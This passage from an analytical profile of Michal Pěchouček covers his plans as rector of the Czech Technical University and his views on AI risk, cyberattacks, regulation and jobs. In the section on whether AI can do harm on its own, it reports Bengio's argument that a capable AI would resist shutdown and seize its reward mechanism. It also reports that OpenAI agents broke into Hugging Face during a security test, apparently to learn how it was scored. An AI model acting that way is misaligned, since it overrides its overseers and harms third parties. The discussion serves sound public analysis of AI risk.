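Pěchouček also wants CTU to join the EuroTech alliance, whose members include the technical universities of Munich, Denmark and Eindhoven, the Swiss federal institute in Lausanne, and the Technion in Israel. He expects joint projects with them to help CTU win more European funding. By June 2026 he had secured talks on joining, but CTU had not become a member.

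He has limited power to carry any of this out. He told *E15* that "the rector is not a CEO of a private company" and has to win people over, according to the Czech Technical University. Faculties control much of the teaching and hiring. When he proposed a minimum monthly salary of 60,000 crowns for assistant professors, he planned to negotiate it with the deans first and change the university's pay rules only if that failed.

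### Twenty start-ups a year

Pěchouček wants CTU to help start 20 companies a year. Jakub Nešetřil, a former start-up founder whom he made vice-rector for entrepreneurship, told the news site Lupa.cz in June 2026 that CTU had produced nine spin-offs in its history, six of them in the previous twelve months (Brejlová, *ČVUT chce být českým Stanfordem*, "CTU wants to be the Czech Stanford"). The new leadership can claim little credit for those six, because Pěchouček had been in office for only about four of those months.

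According to Brejlová, Stanford produces at least 350 start-ups a year. Nešetřil chose a closer comparison, the Technical University of Munich, which produces 100 to 150. Comparing these figures with CTU's nine spin-offs exaggerates a real gap, because a spin-off is based on the university's own research, while a start-up can be any new company that its students or staff create. The target of 20 start-ups a year is therefore easier to reach than 20 spin-offs would be.

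As part of the plan, CTU intends to take smaller stakes in new companies, because a large university stake puts off investors. A tenth of a company that can raise money to grow may well be worth more than a third of one that can't. Deans will be partly responsible for the success of start-ups from their faculties, so they will have less reason to hold on to a good lecturer who wants to leave and found a company. Filip Zelenka praised both changes in an opinion piece for the weekly *Respekt*, republished by CTU as *Michal Pěchouček brought courage to the technical university* (2026). He thought the plan would cost hundreds of millions of crowns and pay for itself over time, but gave no calculation.

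Nešetřil also told Brejlová that founders had to "burn bridges" and leave the university altogether. Pěchouček agreed that successful founders have to stake everything on the company at some point, which a part-time university job makes harder. Pěchouček himself, however, ran his research group at CTU throughout the life of Cognitive Security and became a full professor a year after founding the company. His career suggests that a company can do well with a part-time professor among its founders, at least if others work on it full-time.

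Munich's start-up centre has 500 staff. In proportion to student numbers, CTU's equivalent would have 160, and Nešetřil hopes for about 50. He expects the first results to take around seven years. Pěchouček's term lasts four years and he can serve at most two terms, so he will probably have to seek re-election before those results appear.

The first visible result came in November 2026, when CTU and its partners opened Vector Space, a start-up centre in the National Library of Technology in Prague. According to Brejlová's *Tažení na výchovu podnikatelů a lídrů z vysokých škol pokračuje*, it offers up to twenty teams workspace, mentoring, legal advice and help with investors. The partners include Prague's University of Chemistry and Technology and IOCB Tech Group, which brings chemistry and biochemistry research to market. The centre will probably produce fewer than twenty new companies a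 year, since some teams will fail and others will stay longer than a year.

### The dispute over business influence

By October 2026 Pěchouček had set up a 19-member industrial council to help him remove obstacles to working with companies. Its members include the 3D-printer maker Josef Průša, the entrepreneur Simona Kijonková and Vlček, who had hired him at Avast. Hronová (2026), in *Průša, Kijonková, Vlček a další*, noted that some academics fear business will gain too much influence over universities, and that Pěchouček was taking the opposite approach. Mareš (2026), in *Zakladatelé místo zaměstnanců* ("Founders instead of employees"), described the fear as long-standing among academics.

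Pěchouček told AutoSAP that he would not adapt CTU to short-term tasks, which he said companies do better. Firms usually want a solution within three to six months, he said, while university teams work on problems that will matter in five to ten years. He wants more partnerships like the one with Toyota, which has paid a team under the computer-vision researcher Jiří Matas for about 15 years to work on machine vision for cars. He was equally critical of universities that want companies' money only to pay for their own plans.

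This addresses the worry that CTU could become a cheap repair shop for industry, but not the worry about who chooses the research topics. Long partnerships may be better for research, but a company that pays a team for 15 years can influence its choice of problems far more than one that orders a three-month test, because doctoral students, equipment and careers come to depend on the money.

To reduce this risk, Pěchouček said that CTU should work with a wider range of companies, so that it depends less on any one of them, and he was ready to draw up rules for industry-funded doctoral programmes. These measures would help limit a single sponsor's influence, but would do less to prevent a general drift towards subjects that companies will pay for.

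That drift is a real risk, given how he measures success. He told AutoSAP that a university's usefulness to society is proportional to the money it draws from industry, and that this counts as much as the quality of its publications. Money from industry shows what is useful to companies, but it is a poor guide to the value of mathematics that nobody will apply for decades, or of research whose main users cannot pay for it, such as a method that lets regulators check companies' products.

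## His views on AI risk, jobs and regulation, 2011 to 2026

Since at least 2011, Pěchouček has held that the main danger from AI is people misusing it, but he has become less sure that AI is safe when nobody misuses it. In his January 2011 interview with Radio Prague International, he saw "no way that artificial intelligence can get the intention to harm anybody". He said computers would not take over the planet "unless people will want them to do so". He also expected people to remain better than computers at reasoning "until the end of our lives".

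By June 2026 he was hedging. He told AutoSAP that he did not believe AI would harm people of its own will, then added "Well, not yet". The Czech Technical University's translation of the same interview has "At least not yet", so the hedge is probably his, not a translator's. He recalled Stephen Hawking's warning that AI might one day rebel and said this was not impossible, but he thought people would harm themselves with AI first.

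A month later he told E15 (2026) that around 2010, when people asked him whether AI could eat us alive, he always said that it couldn't, because we could do that ourselves. He said he had expected new viruses, major wars and dangerous dictators to arrive before advanced AI. His recollection matches the 2011 interview, so his doubts about AI itself appear to be more recent.

Of his predictions, the one about reasoning has proved the least accurate. *The AI Revolution of Good and Bad*, a 2024 Gen white paper by Somol, Salat and colleagues, including Pěchouček, states that AI "practically surpasses individual human capabilities in all data-intensive tasks". By November 2026 AI systems were solving mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for decades.

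### Attacks on computers and attacks on people

A month after he joined Avast, Pěchouček said in an interview for its blog that AI was both the biggest threat and the biggest opportunity for cyber security (Avast, 2019). In a TechRadar article from about the same time, he explained the threat mainly in terms of labour. Criminals who automate writing malware spend less time and money on each attack, so they can attack more people.

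After the release of ChatGPT he worried more about scams. In CXOTalk's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2023) he said that 30 per cent of the attacks Gen saw were malware aimed at devices and networks, and 70 per cent were phishing and scams, which he called "cognitive attacks". An effective attack of this kind needs data about the victim, a stolen identity that makes the message seem to come from a friend, and a believable text. Language models can write the text and tailor it to the victim.

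He was most afraid that attackers would automate the whole cycle of sending out several versions of a message, tracking which ones people clicked on, and writing the next batch accordingly. If 2 people in 1,000 clicked on one version and 3 in 1,000 on another, the program would keep the second and vary it again. He thought AI-written malware mattered much less. His own laboratory had shown that ChatGPT could produce it, but criminals had already been producing it with scripts for 15 years.

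The 70 per cent figure comes from a company that sells protection to consumers, and it counts attacks rather than damage. One break-in at a hospital can do more harm than thousands of scam emails. His point about believable text has better evidence. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent test emails to 101 people. Fully automated AI emails got 54 per cent of recipients to click, the same share as emails written by human experts. Ordinary spam got 12 per cent.

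In the white paper, Somol and colleagues explained that attackers had not yet adopted the latest AI on a large scale because cheaper methods still worked. They expected that as people kept their devices better updated, this would change and AI would become a basic tool of all attacks.

In July 2026 Pěchouček told E15 that he had long warned that AI would one day carry out a cyberattack, and that it was now happening. His claim has since gained some support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop (2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. This fits the white paper's economic argument, because attackers took up AI once it was cheap.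 It fits his 2023 remarks less well, since he had expected AI to help scammers far more than hackers.

The Centre also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. In May 2026, according to the Czech Technical University, Pěchouček had said that attack was cheap and defence increasingly expensive. He had in mind attackers like North Korea, and he may be right about a bank or ministry that such an attacker has singled out, but most organisations can still protect themselves with fairly ordinary defences.

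### What he said about Mythos

Pěchouček's main example of a dangerous system in 2026 was Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. He told AutoSAP that it could shut down any corporation in the world, giving Volkswagen as an example. He said that Anthropic had developed it because it feared a state or a criminal group would secretly build something similar, and that the company was giving firms such as Microsoft and Apple a few months to prepare.

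He was right about the head start. When Anthropic (2026) announced *Project Glasswing*, it said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave Microsoft, Apple and other organisations access to Mythos so that they could fix their software before attackers had comparable tools.

The rest of his account is less accurate. Anthropic described Mythos as a general-purpose model whose hacking skills had emerged from broader improvements in coding and reasoning. Fear of other developers explains why Anthropic restricted access to the model, but not why the company built it. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos could carry out a complete attack on a small company network with weak security, which is alarming but far less than shutting down Volkswagen.

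### Can AI do serious harm on its own?

Pěchouček argues for putting misuse first because criminals and hostile states already wish to harm people and AI gives them better means, whereas an AI system would still have to acquire that wish. Garry Kasparov, the former chess champion and an ambassador for Avast, made the same argument to Paris (2023). He said that people "still have the monopoly on evil" and that AI is a tool that "does what we tell it to do".

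Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, argues that an AI system could do serious harm without wanting to. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) he imagined a system that is better than people at reaching goals. Such a system has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because almost any goal is easier to reach if it keeps running and controls more resources. Its designers also cannot write down everything they care about, so it may do what they asked in a way they would hate. If it learns from rewards, its surest way to keep getting them may be to seize control of the reward mechanism and keep people away from it.

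Some people in Czechia share this worry too. A contributor to POSITIV Business & Style's *Umělá inteligence napříč obory* (2025) ("AI across fields") wrote that the greatest risk was a general AI that could achieve any goal better than a person but did not share human values, and that far less work goes into aligning AI with those values than into making it more capable. In May 2026 the Czech Technical University quoted Pěchouček making a similar point, that the impact of research on AI ethics and safety did not match the speed of AI's development.

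Bengio's argument is weakest on probability. He shows how a very capable system could become dangerous, but not how likely developers are to build one with dangerous goals and give it enough freedom to act on them.

At least a small version of the problem is now hard to dismiss. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. This may be consistent with Pěchouček's 2011 claim about intention, because the agents do not seem to have wanted to hurt anyone. It is harder to reconcile with his conclusion that computers will not strike unless people want them to, because nobody is known to have wanted the break-in.

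People contributed to it by setting up the test and failing to isolate the agents. That was carelessness rather than misuse, and Pěchouček leaves it out when he offers a choice between human misuse and the will of the AI. He could have recognized this gap from his own research, since an agent that pursues its own objective can do damage simply because somebody is in the way.

Misuse still accounts for much more of the known damage, so his order of priorities is reasonable for now. It will become harder to defend as companies give agents longer tasks and more access.

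### The gradual loss of decisions

In May 2026 Goldbergerová (2026) quoted Pěchouček as saying that the biggest danger was that people would gradually lose the ability to make decisions for themselves, which he considered completely different from a takeover by machines. A month later he told AutoSAP that the greatest risks lay in cyber security. He may have been thinking of society in the long run in the first interview and of security in the second, but he did not say which danger he would put first.

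He has worried about autonomy since at least 2019, when he told Avast about a "tyranny of convenience". He argued that recommendation systems show people more of what they have already liked, so they mistake what is familiar for what they want. He thought AI could equally well show them good arguments for the other side. By 2023 he wanted websites to explain why they recommended a particular video or article.

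However, he did not want software to judge the news for people. He told CXOTalk that a "manipulation firewall", which would hide false news from users, could not work and would make them less mentally fit. "I don't want this right to be taken away from me," he said of deciding which news to believe.

This danger does not fit his view that the problem is misuse. Someone who lets a chatbot choose what to read, and later whom to vote for, is using the product as its maker intended, and the maker may wish them no harm. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, and his colleagues developed a similar idea much further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system rebelling. Companies and governments that can use machines to do their work depend less on people and so have less reason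 to serve them. If that is right, the danger Pěchouček fears most can also end in a loss of human control.

The evidence for his older complaint about echo chambers is mixed. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the content that some users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. After three months around the 2020 US election, they found no measurable effect on those users' political attitudes. Three months is short, though, and a chatbot that advises someone every day may influence them more than a news feed does.

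### Food, medicines and cars

Pěchouček has favoured regulation since his time at Avast. In his TechRadar article he warned that AI could change society for the worse unless it was carefully regulated. He wrote that facial recognition carried far more risks than benefits. San Francisco had just banned its police and city agencies from using it. The 2024 white paper dealt with liability. An Air Canada chatbot had given a customer wrong information about fares, and the customer won a claim against the airline. Somol and colleagues wanted the law to hold whoever operates an AI tool responsible for what it produces. This rule would give an airline a reason to be careful, but an airline cannot examine a language model as thoroughly as the company that trained it.

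In June 2026 he told AutoSAP that political resistance to AI regulation made no sense, because states already regulate food, medicines and cars. People don't know how companies make a medicine, but they take it because it has been regulated in some way. He wanted similar assurance that ChatGPT would never suggest to his children that they jump under a train.

The comparison is a good argument for having rules, but it does not help much in choosing them, because European states regulate the three products very differently. A company needs approval to sell a medicine or a new type of car, but it can sell most foods without approval if they meet general standards. A medicine also has a fixed composition and a stated use, so a trial can measure its effects. But people use the same chatbot for homework and legal advice, and its maker may change it every few weeks.

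Product rules are also better suited to protecting his children than to stopping the attackers he worries about. A regulator can make OpenAI test how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager, but it cannot make criminals comply, and it cannot recall an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

He told AutoSAP that AI is unregulated, which was wrong at least in the European Union. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *Umělá inteligence* ("Artificial intelligence", 2023) presented the EU's AI Act as the world's first comprehensive law on AI. The Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its first bans took effect in February 2025.

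According to Goldbergerová, Pěchouček does not consider excessive regulation the main reason why the United States and China are ahead of Europe in AI. One of the more informed Czech criticisms of the Act is that it took effect too early. Radim Polčák, a lawyer and vice-rector of Masaryk University, made this his main complaint in a July 2026 interview with E15, *Na nástup umělé inteligence nejsme připraveni, říká prorektor Masarykovy univerzity Polčák* ("We are not ready for AI"). The EU was already amending the Act before all of it applied. Polčák was not against European rules as such. "Kdyby šlo jenom o české právo, tak se s námi nikdo nebaví," he said ("If it were only Czech law, nobody would talk to us").

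The two positions are compatible, because rules can be a minor cause of Europe's lag and still do unnecessary damage if they change while companies are preparing to follow them. A small company suffers more from such changes than Google does, because it may have to pay for the same legal advice twice.

In its leaflet *AI Act v ČR* ("The AI Act in Czechia"), the Czech Telecommunication Office (ČTÚ) acknowledged the hostility that Pěchouček complains about, a strong aversion to new regulation among businesses and the public. It promised that the national law would add nothing to the European requirements.

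According to Brejlová, in *Česko má Radu pro umělou inteligenci, členy jsou Pěchouček nebo Rehák*, Pěchouček joined the Czech government's new AI council in autumn 2026, along with his former associates Vlček, Mařík and Rehák. On the same day, the government approved a bill that would make the Telecommunication Office the main supervisor under the AI Act. The prime minister chairs the council, and its members are unpaid. It gives Pěchouček a formal channel for his views, but it will concentrate on getting the state and companies to use AI. Several members run AI companies, so he may have to press for his warnings to get much attention.

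### Jobs and an AI tax

Pěchouček expects AI to hit the middle class hardest, especially programmers, lawyers and bank analysts. According to the Czech Technical University, he said in May 2026 that the next five years would decide the stability of Western society. He also called for a debate on taxing AI, because he expected states to lose tax revenue as people lost their jobs.

If an employee costs a company 100 crowns, the state might receive 40 of them in income tax and social contributions. If the company replaces the employee with software that costs 20, its profit rises by 80. At the Czech corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, the state gets about 17 crowns of that profit, and possibly nothing from a foreign software supplier, so it loses revenue. A tax on AI may not be the best way to recover the loss, because almost every program now contains some AI and the tax would be hard to define.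 A higher tax on profits would avoid that problem.

He was more reassuring in E15 that July. He thought the last stage of automation, with no human supervision, would be too expensive to be worthwhile, so people would keep some role in production and software development. He said workers would lose their jobs to people who could work with AI, not to AI itself. This is less comforting than it sounds, because if one such person can do the work of three, two people still need new jobs. He also expected demand for psychologists to grow well beyond demand for software engineers, and wanted more psychologists so that fewer people would use chatbots for therapy.

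His most specific claim about jobs is wrong. He told AutoSAP that half of all software engineering graduates in the United States were already unemployed, and both English translations give the same figure. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, used 2023 census data to put unemployment among recent graduates at 6.1 per cent in computer science and 7.5 per cent in computer engineering. Another 16.5 per cent of employed computer science graduates had jobs that don't normally require a degree. Even if they are counted as unemployed, the total for computer science is a little over a fifth.

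Things have become harder for young people since then, but not nearly enough to make his figure right. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The gap is serious, but it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of these young people are unemployed, because some will have found other work.

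Pěchouček told E15 that his forecast of big changes within five years was a personal feeling, and probably an understatement. His record suggests some caution about the timing, since he told AutoSAP that ten years earlier he had expected driverless cars to be common by the time of the interview. He attributed the delay to economic conditions because he considered the technical problem more or less solved. The automation of office work could be delayed in the same way, as a company may take years to reorganise around a program that can already do the job.

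### Mathematics and programming

As rector he has to decide how to prepare students for this labour market. In Czech Radio's *Matematika je pod brutálním útokem AI* ("Mathematics is under brutal attack from AI") of 22 November 2026, he said that universities must keep teaching the foundations of computing, such as what an algorithm is and how much memory it needs, even though "ten program jako takový se už nepíše rukama" ("the program as such is no longer written by hand"). He also expected AI to check assignments that another AI had written, and said of this, "Je to trošku dystopické, ale je to tak" ("It's a bit dystopian, but that's how it is").

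Students used to learn much of that theory by writing programs that were too slow or ran out of memory and then working out why. If one machine writes the program and another marks it, students can miss both the mistake and the reason for it. Teaching the foundations will therefore probably require more work without AI, such as oral exams or exercises on paper.

In July he had told E15 that anyone who mastered mathematics and physics need not fear technological change. As career advice, that is harder to believe if AI threatens mathematical work too. It may still be good advice about education, because people who understand a proof or a program can better judge what a machine has produced.

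He also claims that mathematics protects people against disinformation and manipulation. It can help readers spot a misleading statistic, but it does little to expose the scams he described in 2023, which use stolen identities and personal details. In a 2024 white paper, he and his co-authors warned that even the smartest and most educated people can fall for manipulation.

In spring 2026 he signed a petition for a general restriction on smartphones in schools, because he thinks they disrupt children's attention. At CTU he wants to combine software engineering with subjects such as biomedicine and architecture, partly because he expects fewer people to apply for computer science alone. He told E15 that accrediting new programmes takes a very long time, but he wants to get the changes through during his term.
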